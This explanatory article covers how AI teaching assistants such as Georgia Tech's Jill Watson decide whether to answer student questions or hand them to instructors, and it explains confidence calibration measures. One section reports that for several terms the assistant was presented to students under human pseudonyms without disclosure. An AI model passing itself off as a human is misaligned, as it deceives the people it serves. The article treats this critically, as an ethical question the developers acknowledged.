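# When AI teaching assistants answer course questions and when they pass them to human instructors

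## What an AI teaching assistant can do with a question it may get wrong

An AI teaching assistant is software that answers students' questions about a course, on the course's discussion forum or in a chat window. It usually serves a large or online university course, and the questions range from deadlines and grading rules to the subject itself. Some of its answers are wrong, so each system needs some rule, written or not, for the questions it shouldn't settle alone. Those questions usually go to an instructor, which here means anyone on the course staff who answers questions, including human teaching assistants. The software abstains when it gives no answer to a question, and it defers if it abstains so that a person can answer instead.

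### Why courses automate answers

In an online course, the forum replaces the classroom, and students write a lot there. Georgia Tech taught the same artificial intelligence course online and on campus in autumn 2016. Goel and Polepeddi (2018) report in *Jill Watson* that the online section made more than 12,000 forum contributions and the campus section fewer than 2,000. The online section had three times as many students, so each student posted about twice as much on average.

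Questions also come in bursts. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculus course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, where students posted nearly 700 questions during three weeks of exam preparation. Weekends, when instructors are hardest to find, were among the forum's busiest times. Online students can't catch the lecturer after class. *A Step Towards Adaptive Online Learning* (Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues) reports that in one graduate course, the median wait for a staff reply was 7.09 hours in the year before the course got an AI teaching assistant.

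Automation looks feasible because students' questions repeat. "Students tend to ask the same questions over and over again," says Ashok Goel, the professor behind the Georgia Tech course, in Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant*. For example, they may ask how long the report should be, which software libraries they may use, or whether they can work together. The answers mostly stay the same from term to term, even though the wording of the questions changes. If software can answer even a fraction of these questions, instructors have more time for new ones.

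### From question to answer

Suppose a student types: "Can I submit the project two days late if I was ill?"

A present-day assistant searches the course material before it writes a reply. Before term, the staff supply documents such as the syllabus, slides, assignment sheets and perhaps their answers from earlier years. The software cuts these into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way and picks out the passages with the closest numbers, a step called retrieval. A language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) then uses the question and those passages to write a reply. Many assistants also cite the passages, which, as *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) points out, lets students trace an answer back to the course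 material.

*A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Kweon, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant used in a programming course with 477 students in South Korea. The course's 59 lecture materials were stored as 1,502 passages, and the software retrieved the five best matches for each question. It also rewrote the question before searching. If a student asks when Project 1 is due and then "What is the task about?", a search on the second message alone would probably miss the relevant passages because that message doesn't mention Project 1. The model's standing instructions included basic course logistics and the current date and time, without which questions about lateness are hard to answer.

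The assistant can get the illness question wrong in several ways. The search may return last year's policy, or the penalty for late homework when the student asked about the project. The right passage may leave extensions to the instructor's discretion. Or the documents may not mention illness. A language model can produce an equally fluent reply in each case.

Better models fix only part of this. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) scored answers from 0 to 5. Answers from time-pressed educators scored 2.92, while most of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored 3.335 or more. The tool that came out of that project still sends its drafts to an educator first. General skill helps a lot with beginners' programming questions, but it can't reveal whether a particular instructor would accept a particular student's doctor's note if nobody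 ever wrote that down.

A correct answer can also be unsuitable for the student. The instructor of the EPFL course deleted 44.7% of the AI's answers during the term. The instructor explained that the usual problem was not factual error, but that the answer was too complicated for the student or addressed a different reading of the question. EPFL had chosen a small model because of cost and privacy, so the exact percentage is probably a poor guide to the strongest current systems, but they may still fail in the same ways.

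### What can happen to the question

The simplest outcome is that the assistant answers without involving an instructor, for example, "Yes, up to 48 hours with a medical certificate. See the syllabus." This saves the student an afternoon of waiting, but if the policy is out of date, the student may not find out until the work is graded.

The assistant can give the same answer with a warning. According to Caltech's guide to Bots++, an assistant for a course discussion forum, staff can put their own disclaimer before everything the software writes. At EPFL, the AI's answer appeared almost immediately, labeled as the model's, and the instructor then endorsed, edited, commented on or deleted it, typically within 24 hours. That review is a good safeguard for a question about limits and series, but it may come too late for a student whose project is due that night.

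The assistant can also send its answer to an instructor as a draft, which the student sees only after a person approves it. *EduMod-LLM* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in a Berkeley data science course with 1,133 undergraduates. Students could opt in to help from an assistant named Edison. For each question, the human teaching assistants decided whether to have Edison write a draft, and they could edit the draft before posting it. AIDA, the assistant in *Oversight in Action* (2024), also writes drafts for instructors, and it searches past years' answers that an instructor may have forgotten or never seen.

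Drafts and answers with warnings are both AI-written text offered provisionally. Instructors judge the drafts, and students judge the answers with warnings. If an answer gives the late policy from before it changed in September, an instructor will probably notice, but a student who asked because they didn't know the policy may not. In the first term of JeepyTA, the assistant that Liu and colleagues built, staff approved 22 of its 89 replies to questions, and some of the replies they turned down were accurate but long-winded.

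On a public forum, the assistant can also stay silent. Jill Watson, the early Georgia Tech assistant, did this unless its score for a question exceeded 97%. The illness question then stays in the list for instructors to read, and the student is no worse off than without the assistant. This works only because somebody reads the forum. In a private chat, nobody else would see the question, and an assistant that didn't reply would seem broken.

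That leaves forwarding and referral, which are easy to confuse and very different for the student.

In forwarding, the system itself sends the question to an instructor. *A Virtual Teaching Assistant for Personalized Learning* (Benedetto, Cremonesi and Parenti, 2019) proposes a design for this. The software attaches a confidence level to its answer. If the level is too low, a server sends the question and the proposed answer to a human teaching assistant, who checks the answer and corrects it if necessary. The server then sends the result to the student and stores the question and answer so that the software can use them when a similar question comes up. The paper gives no figures on how the design performed.

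In referral, the system tells the student to contact an instructor but doesn't notify anyone else. JeepyTA was originally instructed to "advise the student to seek additional guidance" from named staff when the stored answer didn't fit. The OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026) describes the same behaviour in later versions, which direct students to staff or official course documents when a detail is missing. This is better than guessing, but **the question reaches a person only if the student acts.** The student has to find the address, explain the situation again and wait for another reply. If they don't, instructors may never learn that there was a question. An instructor may happen to see the exchange on a forum, but not in a chat window. The extra steps are also a lot to ask of a student who has been ill and is already late.

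*Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) suggests how many students would contact an instructor themselves, though its setup was somewhat different. Its programming tool gave AI hints and let students request an instructor's feedback when a hint fell short. Students rated 146 of 673 hints unhelpful and requested an instructor's feedback in 16 of those 146 cases. Some of the other 130 were presumably resolved without an instructor, perhaps with a friend's help, so not all of those students were left stuck. Still, about nine times in ten, students didn't use the tool's built-in way to ask, and they would probably be no more likely to write an email.

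Some assistants abstain without referring the student to a person. The campus tutor in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports an evidence gap when it finds no suitable course passage. The system in Brisson, Segarra and Smits's *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) restates what it covers and invites the student to rephrase. Rephrasing helps if the question was vague, but it won't get the illness question answered if the syllabus doesn't mention illness.

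### What sets off the hand-over

It's natural to imagine a number behind all this, with the software answering when it is sure enough and calling a person when it isn't. Some systems do work that way, but a hand-over can have any of five triggers:

- A low score. Besides the design by Benedetto and colleagues, the first JeepyTA used one: it measured how similar the student's question was to each stored answer, and treated a best match below 0.70 as too weak to rely on. Liu and colleagues picked that value after looking at 50 test cases. A weak match didn't always lead to a person, since JeepyTA could answer general questions from the model's own knowledge.
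- A failed check. The campus tutor's search for a qualifying passage either succeeds or fails, and no estimate of confidence comes into it.
- A topic rule, under which certain subjects go to people however good the answer might be. In the South Korean course, staff took critical and grade-related questions in live sessions or on a separate question board, and encouraged students to use the assistant for general questions about content and code. The illness question would probably have belonged with the staff.
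- The student's request, as in the hint tool that Phung and colleagues tested.
- The instructor's choice. Berkeley's teaching assistants decided when Edison should write at all, and Bots++ has a setting under which it responds to nobody until someone on the staff triggers it.

A single system can combine these approaches. JeepyTA lets instructors choose which forum categories need their approval, and according to the OECD chapter, it has also used separate models to decide whether a reply appears immediately or waits.

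Deciding when an assistant should defer is separate from deciding what it does next. When its confidence score is low, it can stay silent, draft an answer, forward the question or refer the student elsewhere. A description such as "the system defers when it's unsure" omits what matters most to the student, which is whether anyone will now read the question.

### Score, threshold, coverage and precision

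A confidence score is a number or label that indicates how likely the system's answer is to be right. The score can be trusted only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence closely matches actual accuracy. The threshold is the confidence level above which the system answers by itself.

Suppose 100 questions arrive in a week and the threshold is 80%. Sixty of the system's answers score above the threshold, so it posts them, and 54 are correct. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is 60%. Precision, the share of its posted answers that are correct, is 54 out of 60, or 90%.

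Now the staff raise the threshold to 95%. Thirty answers clear it, and 29 are correct. Precision rises to about 97%, while coverage falls to 30%. Of the 30 answers the software no longer posts, 25 were right and five were wrong. So 25 students now wait for an instructor to tell them what the software would have told them at once, while five students avoid a wrong answer. That may be worthwhile if the questions are about illness and deadlines, but it may not be if they are about where to find the slides.

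Brisson and colleagues tested four methods on 195 real student questions to see how well each could identify the kind of help the student wanted and the course concept involved. Hand-written language rules gave an identification for 32% of the questions, and 73% of those identifications were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, covered 95% with 60% correct. A small Mistral model never abstained and was correct on 18%. These accuracy figures measure how often each method understood the question, not how often it could answer correctly. Because they come from four different methods, they also don't show what one system would gain by changing its threshold for abstaining. The Mistral model, for example, was simply bad at the task. The rules were right to abstain on 37 of the 133 messages they left unclassified, because those 37 were social or off-topic.

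Brisson and colleagues defend the cautious method by arguing that the two kinds of failure aren't equally harmful. A misread question leads to a wrong answer that gives the student no sign of trouble, whereas a refusal at least starts a recovery, in their case a request to rephrase. The argument is good as long as the recovery happens. For the student who was ill, an instructor has to see the question before the deadline passes, and a referral alone doesn't ensure that.

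## How Jill Watson decided which questions to answer

Georgia Tech has run some version of Jill Watson since January 2016. Its developers have rebuilt the software several times, and most rebuilds changed which questions it left to people. The 2016 version replied only when it scored an answer very highly. The version published in 2024 always replies, though sometimes only to state that it has no answer, and it adds a warning to answers that fail a check.

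### 2016: a stored answer and a score above 97%

Jill Watson started in a course on knowledge-based artificial intelligence in Georgia Tech's online master's program in computer science. About 300 students took the course each term. According to Georgia Tech, the developers used about 40,000 forum posts to gather all the questions students had asked since the course opened in autumn 2014.

The first version of Jill Watson could only reuse answers that human teaching assistants had given to earlier questions. It stored these questions and answers by category. As Goel and Polepeddi describe it, the software assigned a new question to a category, retrieved an answer stored there, and returned that answer if its confidence in the category was above 97%. It checked for new questions every 15 minutes between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., roughly a human assistant's working hours, and skipped any that a person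 had already answered.

The 97% score measured the software's confidence that it had recognized the kind of question. Georgia Tech's article wrongly describes it as certainty that the answer was correct. If a student asked when Project 1 was due, the software could correctly recognize a question about the Project 1 deadline, with high confidence, and still return last year's date.

The software could also misread the question. Early on, a student asked about organizing a meet-up to go over the video lessons, and the software produced an answer about a textbook that could supplement them. Polepeddi explained that it "would get stuck on keywords."

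Students never saw Jill Watson's early answers, because the software posted them in a forum that only staff could see. Once the answers improved, human teaching assistants checked each one that passed the 97% confidence threshold and posted the correct ones themselves. They stopped checking in March 2016, and from then on the software posted every answer that passed the threshold.

When Jill Watson's confidence in an answer was below 97%, the question stayed on the forum for the staff, so holding back did little harm beyond making the student wait. The developers' high threshold makes sense if one wrong answer is about as bad as 32 needless waits.

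Goel and Polepeddi give no percentages for spring 2016, but they report that the software answered "only a small percentage of questions" and that its answers were nearly always correct or close to it. That's encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a score of 97% meant 97% accuracy, even for the categories. Georgia Tech said it wanted the software to answer 40% of all questions by the end of 2016.

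### The students didn't know it was software

The course listed Jill Watson among its teaching staff, and Goel didn't tell students what it was until April 26, 2016. One student, Tyson Bailey, had posted his suspicions on the forum in February. (He was taking a course on artificial intelligence, and he had already asked Goel by email whether Goel was a computer.)

The developers kept concealing the AI's identity for two more terms. The question-answering software was called "Ian Braun" in autumn 2016 and "Cassidy Kimball" in spring 2017. The human teaching assistants also used pseudonyms, so that students couldn't work out who was real by searching for names online. Each time, the developers told students the truth near the end of term. Goel and Polepeddi describe the students' reactions as overwhelmingly positive, and a university review board had approved the experiments. Still, they list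 telling people about AI agents among the ethical questions their work raised. In *AI-Powered Learning*, Goel (2020) acknowledged that the 2016 experiment "contained a degree of deception."

The secrecy probably also limited what the software could do with a doubtful answer. If a teaching assistant called Ian Braun had attached confidence scores to his replies, students would have realized he was software. The software could therefore only post an answer without a score or not reply. Students had no reason to treat its answers with more caution than anyone else's, so the confidence threshold was their only protection against wrong ones.

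### 2017: two sets of figures for one term

The third version of Jill Watson, in use by spring 2017, mapped each question to a set of concepts and used those to find a stored answer. It no longer used IBM's Watson tools. Goel and Polepeddi report that it answered 34% of the questions about the course's three assignments, and that 91% of all its answers were correct. If that accuracy held for the assignment questions, about 31 of every 100 got a correct answer from the software, three got a wrong one, and 66 were left for a person.

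Goel's 2020 report gives lower figures for the same term, with coverage of about 20% and precision of about 80%. The lower coverage makes sense if it covers questions on the whole forum, since the software was best at repetitive subjects like assignments. The gap between 91% and 80% precision is harder to explain, though the developers may have graded different samples. On either set of figures, the software fell short of the 40% goal.

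The 80% precision figure for the spring 2017 software isn't evidence for or against the 97% threshold. The 2018 chapter says that a different program was answering questions by then, and it mentions no threshold for that program. The 2020 report groups the spring 2017 software with the "2016" agent, which it describes by its 97% rule, so readers could wrongly conclude that a 97% threshold produced only 80% precision and that the software was badly overconfident.

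### 2019: answers from the syllabus

Goel says the developers started again because the share of questions the software answered correctly had stopped rising by 2017, and because they were uneasy about the deception and about bias in a companion program. That program could congratulate an expectant father but ignore a student's pregnancy.

The 2019 version took its answers from the course syllabus. If a student asked when Assignment 2 was due, for example, commercial machine-learning classifiers first put the question into a general category. Georgia Tech's own program then picked out the details, here the assignment and the due date, and looked up the answer.

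*Agent Smith* (Goel, Sikka and Gregori, 2022) lists the question categories, which include office hours, prerequisites, late work and disability accommodations. The developers wrote templates for each category, such as 31 ways of asking about late work, and a program filled in the blanks. For one course, the program produced 24,587 questions to train the classifiers.

This meant people decided in advance what the software could answer. If the student from the previous section, who was ill, asked to hand in a project two days late, the software would probably file the question under late work and return the late-work policy. That category could be right, but the student still wouldn't know whether a doctor's note makes a difference.

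When the software had no answer, it suggested the closest questions it had been trained on. This is useful to a student who phrased an answerable question oddly, but not to one whose question the syllabus doesn't cover.

The software also moved to its own thread on the forum, with a notice that it was a virtual assistant. Students who now knew this tested it with questions such as "What is the meaning of life?" The developers then got better questions by changing how they introduced the software. In the first weeks of autumn 2019 they introduced it as an AI teaching assistant, and the syllabus could answer only 22 of the 60 questions it received. They reintroduced it to the same students as a syllabus agent, and over the same number of weeks 72 of 80 questions were answerable. The new name may not explain the whole improvement, because the students may also have grown bored with teasing the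 software. Even so, without changing the software, a course can evidently reduce the number of questions its assistant must turn away.

By the end of January 2020, the developers had programmed the software to forward a question to the teacher when it couldn't answer or had low confidence in its answer. It sent several recommended answers with the question. The teacher chose the best one, and the software delivered it to the student and used the choice to classify similar questions later. Students could also mark an answer "#no," which sent their original question to the teacher. Goel's report doesn't state the confidence level that triggered forwarding, how many questions teachers received, or how quickly they replied.

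The syllabus version spread beyond its first course. *Jill Watson and AskJill* (Bassett, Carragher and colleagues, 2022) lists four courses that used Jill Watson in spring 2022, with 2,635 enrollments in total.

### Higher precision, more wrong answers

Goel's 2020 report compares about 20% coverage and 80% precision in spring 2017 with over 96% and over 86% in autumn 2019. Both numbers went up, which looks like improvement on every front. The January 2020 update then gives 95% and 92%. Here is what those percentages mean for 100 questions:

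| | Spring 2017 | Autumn 2019 | January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 16 | 83 | 87 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| No answer | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Between 2017 and autumn 2019, the software's precision rose by six points, but the number of wrong answers more than tripled because it answered almost five times as often. A student deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the precision. An instructor who wants to know how many students the software will mislead also needs to know its coverage.

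The percentages in the table are not quite shares of the same things, although the table is built as if they were. Precision must be the share of given answers that were correct. Goel defines it as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but software that answers only 20% of questions can't answer 80% of all questions correctly. The arithmetic above is therefore sound on that point.

Coverage is harder to compare. The 2017 software worked on the general forum, among questions meant for anyone, while the 2019 software worked on its own thread. The 2019 coverage figure also probably leaves out questions that the syllabus couldn't answer. The January update refers to coverage of "valid questions," and the autumn numbers also suggest that the figure covers only those. Students asked 140 questions in those first weeks, and only 94 were valid. If the software couldn't answer the others,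 as Goel states, it can't have covered 96% of all questions.

The increase is smaller if every question asked in 2019 is counted. While the software was called "AI teaching assistant," about 37 in 100 questions were valid, which works out to roughly five wrong answers per 100 questions. Under the syllabus name, the figure is about 12. Both figures rest on the generous assumption that the software never gave a wrong answer to an invalid question. Both are higher than the 2017 figure of four, though the first is only barely higher.

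The software could also answer a large share of the questions in a dedicated thread without answering many overall. In summer 2019, it answered 136 valid questions in the artificial intelligence course, a modest number for a course whose forum had drawn more than 12,000 contributions in one autumn term. Goel suggests that the developers' work on the syllabus had made answers easier to find, so students had less need to ask.

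The 2019 software gave five times as many correct answers per 100 questions as the 2017 software, and it gave them quickly. But human assistants were there to answer the 80 questions that the 2017 software left unanswered, so much of the gain was in speed and staff time, and it came with more wrong answers.

### 2024: answer anyway, with a warning

In autumn 2023 Georgia Tech began using a ChatGPT-based version of Jill Watson, which could answer questions about the subject as well as the syllabus. Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Jill Watson: A Virtual Teaching Assistant powered by ChatGPT*.

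ChatGPT first rewrites the student's question so that it makes sense alone. It then sorts the question into one of four types: questions about the course, questions about Jill Watson itself, greetings, and everything else. Anything in the last group gets a fixed message asking the student to rephrase. A separate filter screens both questions and replies for abusive content. Course questions go through these steps:

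1. The software compares the question with passages from the course documents and keeps the 20 most similar.
2. It gives ChatGPT the top five, with instructions to answer from those passages alone, to cite the document and page, and to admit it if the answer isn't there.
3. ChatGPT checks whether the reply is really an answer. If the reply only reports that the information is missing, or suggests contacting the staff, the software goes back to step 2 with the next five passages.
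4. If the reply is an answer, ChatGPT judges whether the five passages imply it. Researchers call this a test of textual entailment.
5. If the passages imply the answer, the software labels its confidence high and sends the answer. If they don't, it labels its confidence low and sends the answer with a warning that the student should check it.
6. If all four batches of passages fail to produce an answer, the software returns its reply with the low label.

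The "high" and "low" labels show whether an answer passed a check. They don't correspond to percentages, and there is no threshold. The low label covers both answers that go beyond the course documents and may be invented, and statements that the documents don't cover the question. The second kind hardly needs a warning.

A reply rated "high" can still be false. If last year's syllabus is among the documents, a reply that gives last year's deadline will pass the test. The same model writes and judges the answer, so it may repeat its own misreading. The search also stops at the first reply that counts as an answer. If that reply is unsupported, the student gets it with a warning, even if the sixth passage would have answered the question.

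Taneja, Maiti and colleagues chose the wording of the entailment test that caught the most unsupported answers. That's a sensible priority, but this wording probably also puts warnings on some good answers. They don't report how often the test caught unsupported answers or flagged good ones.

The biggest change since 2016 is who handles doubtful answers. The original software withheld them and left the question to an instructor, while the 2024 software gives them to the student to check. Students can easily check a definition against the textbook. Expecting them to check an answer about an unwritten policy is much less reasonable, because they have nothing to check it against.

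Taneja, Maiti and colleagues note that the first deployment of this version had neither the entailment warning nor the citations. In one conversation from that deployment, a student asked for introductory resources on the course's "RPM" project. The software pointed to a lesson and expanded the abbreviation as "Resource Planning and Management." The student happened to know enough to object, and the software then gave the right expansion, Raven's Progressive Matrices (a kind of visual puzzle used in intelligence tests).

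When the documents didn't contain an answer, the software sometimes referred students to staff. One student asked for the grading rubric for the first homework. The software replied that its material didn't include the rubric and recommended looking in Canvas, the course's online platform, or contacting the instructor.

According to *Georgia Tech's Jill Watson Outperforms ChatGPT in Real Classrooms* (Georgia Tech, 2025), Jill Watson "only responds when sufficient verified course material is available." The published steps are less strict, since an answer that fails the check still goes to the student.

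### The 150-question test

Taneja, Maiti and colleagues compared three systems: the ChatGPT version, the older syllabus version, and OpenAI's Assistants service, which let developers build a chatbot on their own files. Four students wrote 150 questions from the syllabus, electronic textbook and video transcripts of an artificial intelligence course. They deliberately included some that the documents couldn't answer, for which the right reply was "I don't know." Human graders passed or failed each answer, then marked which failures were confusing and which were harmful, meaning they contained misleading information that could hurt a student.

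The ChatGPT version passed on 76.7% of the questions, OpenAI's service on 31.3%, and the older Jill Watson on 26.0%. The paper also reports that 5.7% and 16.5% of answers from the two ChatGPT-based systems were harmful, but those are shares of each system's failures. As counts and shares of all 150 questions, the results look like this:

| | ChatGPT-based Jill Watson | OpenAI's Assistants | Older Jill Watson |
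|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 115 (76.7%) | 47 (31.3%) | 39 (26.0%) |
| Failed | 35 (23.3%) | 103 (68.7%) | 111 (74.0%) |
| Harmful | 2 (1.3%) | 17 (11.3%) | not reported |
| Confusing | 22 (14.7%) | 75 (50.0%) | 67 (44.7%) |

The conversion makes Jill Watson look better because OpenAI's service also failed far more often. OpenAI's service was about three times as likely to be harmful when it failed, but more than eight times as likely across all questions. Jill Watson's rate is based on only two harmful answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Goel's *The Return of Jill Watson* gives slightly different results for what appears to be the same comparison, with a 78.7% pass rate and 2.7% of failures harmful, which would be about one harmful answer instead of two.

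The older version's 26% is far below the 95% coverage and 92% precision that Goel reported for it in 2020, probably again because the questions were different. The 2020 figures are for questions that the syllabus could answer, but many of the 150 questions came from a textbook and lectures that the older version was not built to handle.

The paper doesn't report how many of Jill Watson's 35 failed answers carried the low-confidence label, which would be the most useful result for deciding when to defer. The label would be an excellent signal for sending a question to an instructor if it appeared on nearly all the failed answers and few of the good ones, but useless if it appeared equally often on both. The pass rate would be 76.7% in either case, so it can't show which is true.

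The test is also dated, because both ChatGPT-based systems ran on a version of GPT-3.5 from late 2023. Current models would probably do much better with the same passages, but they may still be less accurate with some sources than others. Goel reports that in tests before deployment, the software got about 75–80% of questions right when the answers came from sources such as the syllabus, and typically more than 90% when they came from textbooks. The syllabus contains deadlines and late penalties, so the software was weaker on the questions where a wrong answer can lead a student to lose marks.

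### Since 2025: asking the student, and showing the source

The newest version, MuDoC, combines text with images from the course documents. According to Karan Taneja's project page, Georgia Tech deployed it as Jill Watson in the artificial intelligence course in autumn 2025. *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) describes how it decides what to do.

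Before each step, the model (GPT-4.1) assesses what the student wants and whether it has found enough material. It then does a quick search to understand an unfamiliar term, does a fuller search, asks the student a question, or gives a final answer. The paper doesn't describe an entailment test or a confidence label. Asking the student a question, like asking them to rephrase, can't help when the documents don't contain the answer.

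MuDoC also makes answers easier to check. Clicking a citation opens the source document and highlights the passage. In *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2025), 30 graduate students solved one problem with a text-only chatbot and then another with an earlier version of MuDoC. Twenty found MuDoC more trustworthy, most often because of its links to sources, and three preferred the text-only system. Some used the links to look for invented content. However, all the students used MuDoC second, after practicing on the other system, and they did no better on the problems with it.

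The 2026 paper gives a reason not to rely too heavily on students' impressions. In a randomized trial with 124 online participants, people who studied cell division with a text-only chatbot found it more engaging and easier to use than a search tool for the textbook. They scored 6.55 out of 10 on the test, compared with 6.77 for the search tool and 7.24 for MuDoC. Only the difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant, and the trial measured learning, not whether the answers were correct. Even so, the result is worrying for any design that, like the "#no" option, relies on students to notice bad answers.

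Other recent evaluations look at what happens to students who use the software. *Generalizing a Highly Configurable Analytics Pipeline to Replicate and Support Educational Research* (2026), for instance, revisits a comparison of final scores between students who used Jill Watson and students who didn't. This comparison can't show whether the software answered the right questions, and keener students may have been more likely to use it, which would skew the results.

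The software is getting easier to adopt. AI-ALOE's *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from the research institute that Goel directs, reports that instructors can now upload their materials and have an assistant for their course in under an hour. *Bidirectional Feedback-Based Personalization of Learning using Multi-tier AI* counts more than 17,000 student questions, from 1,102 students in 24 class sections since autumn 2023, but the accuracy figures that Goel and Georgia Tech give for the ChatGPT version come from questions written for testing. Grading a few hundred of the answers students received, and noting which ones carried a low-confidence warning, would show whether the warning identifies the questions that an instructor should have received.

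## How confidence in an answer is estimated

Neither Jill Watson's 97% score nor its later "high" label showed how likely an answer was to be right, although both appeared to. Developers can compute a number from almost any part of an AI teaching assistant and call it confidence, so what a score means depends on how it was computed.

### Supported, true or suitable

A score may measure whether the answer follows from the course documents, whether it is true, or whether it suits the student who asked.

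Suppose the syllabus still contains last year's rule, which allows 48 extra hours with a medical certificate, but the instructor now allows only 24. If the assistant tells the student who was ill "48 hours," the documents support its answer, but the answer is false. An answer can also be true without support in the documents, because language models learn a lot about subjects like Python from their general training.

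A correct answer can still be unsuitable for the student who asked. At EPFL, five calculus instructors rated AI answers to 150 questions that the course instructor had chosen as representative. Barghorn and colleagues report that 75.3% of the answers were fully correct, but fewer than half fully matched the kind of help the student wanted. The model did well when students wanted an explanation, and badly when they wanted a hint or a check of their own work. If a student asks for a hint, a full solution spoils the exercise, even if it is correct and uses the course's notation.

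### Calibration error and AUROC

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares calibration to weather forecasting. It rains on about 70% of the days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy. Researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

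AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5. For example, if three correct answers score 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers score 70 and 50, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

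If the correct answers instead had scores of 99, 98 and 96, and the wrong answers had 97 and 95, the order would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But average confidence would be 97%, while only 60% of the answers are right. **A score can therefore rank answers well and still be badly calibrated**, because changing the scores without reordering them affects calibration but not ranking.

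Confidence scores can also be well calibrated without showing which answers are likely to be wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that calibration error is zero when every answer gets a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. For example, if 75% of an assistant's answers are right and the software labels every answer "75%," the labels are accurate on average but don't help staff decide which answers to check. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

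*AB-RAG* (2026) has a real example of a score that is much better at ranking. The system answers questions from retrieved passages and splits its answers into high and low confidence. In one test, 57.6% of the high-confidence answers were right, and none of the 61 low-confidence answers were. A score like that is very useful for deciding what to hold back. But the paper's summary, that high-confidence answers are "usually right," is generous, since on a harder set of questions only 36.5% of them were. (The test counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly, which probably made all these figures look worse.)

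Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If staff grade a sample of answers and find that 60% of those scored around 97 are right, they can treat a score of 97 as a 60% chance of being right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes methods of this kind, which calibrate scores from outside the model using data the developers have set aside. With 100 graded answers at one confidence level, the margin of error is about six points when accuracy is near 90%, enough to tell 90% from 75% but not from 95%. The correction may stop working when the questions change, and it can't help if right and wrong answers get the same score.

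### Probabilities from a classifier

A classifier sorts a question into one of several categories and gives each category a score. Running one takes very little computation, but people first have to label examples or write rules.

The dimensional modeling assistant that Brisson and colleagues built uses rules to add up points for clues about what the student wants: three for a telling verb, two for a logical connector, four for a discourse marker and five for a sentence pattern. If no kind of request reaches three points, as when the only clue is one connector, the software labels the question "UNCERTAIN" and passes it to a language model to classify. The total is easy to inspect, but it isn't a probability, and like Jill Watson's 97% score, it only measures how well the software has recognized the question.

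Developers can instead train a classifier to predict whether an answer will be right. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained one on the language model's internal activations for questions with known answers. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse on questions from a different collection than its training questions. This is a concern for courses because many instructors change their assignments every year so that last year's answers won't work.

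### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact answer. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial services don't reveal them.

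The raw probability of an answer falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 77%, and an answer of 20 tokens has 36%. Developers usually correct for this by averaging over the tokens. Differences in wording are harder to correct for. "It's due on Friday" and "The deadline is Friday" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them, so an answer may have a low probability only because there are other ways to phrase it.

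Reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards preferred answers, can also make a model's probabilities less reliable, and the models students use have been through it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after its initial training on text, but much less closely after reinforcement learning.

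### The model's stated confidence

The easiest method to set up is to ask the model to give a percentage for its confidence along with its answer. This needs no access to the model's internals and little extra computing. The weakness, according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, is that the percentage is just more generated text. Training on human writing teaches a model how people express confidence, which is different from how often the model is right.

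ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested how well this works. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are very expensive. Someone who guessed among four options every time, and honestly stated 25%, would score 0.1875.

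The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. Almost all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

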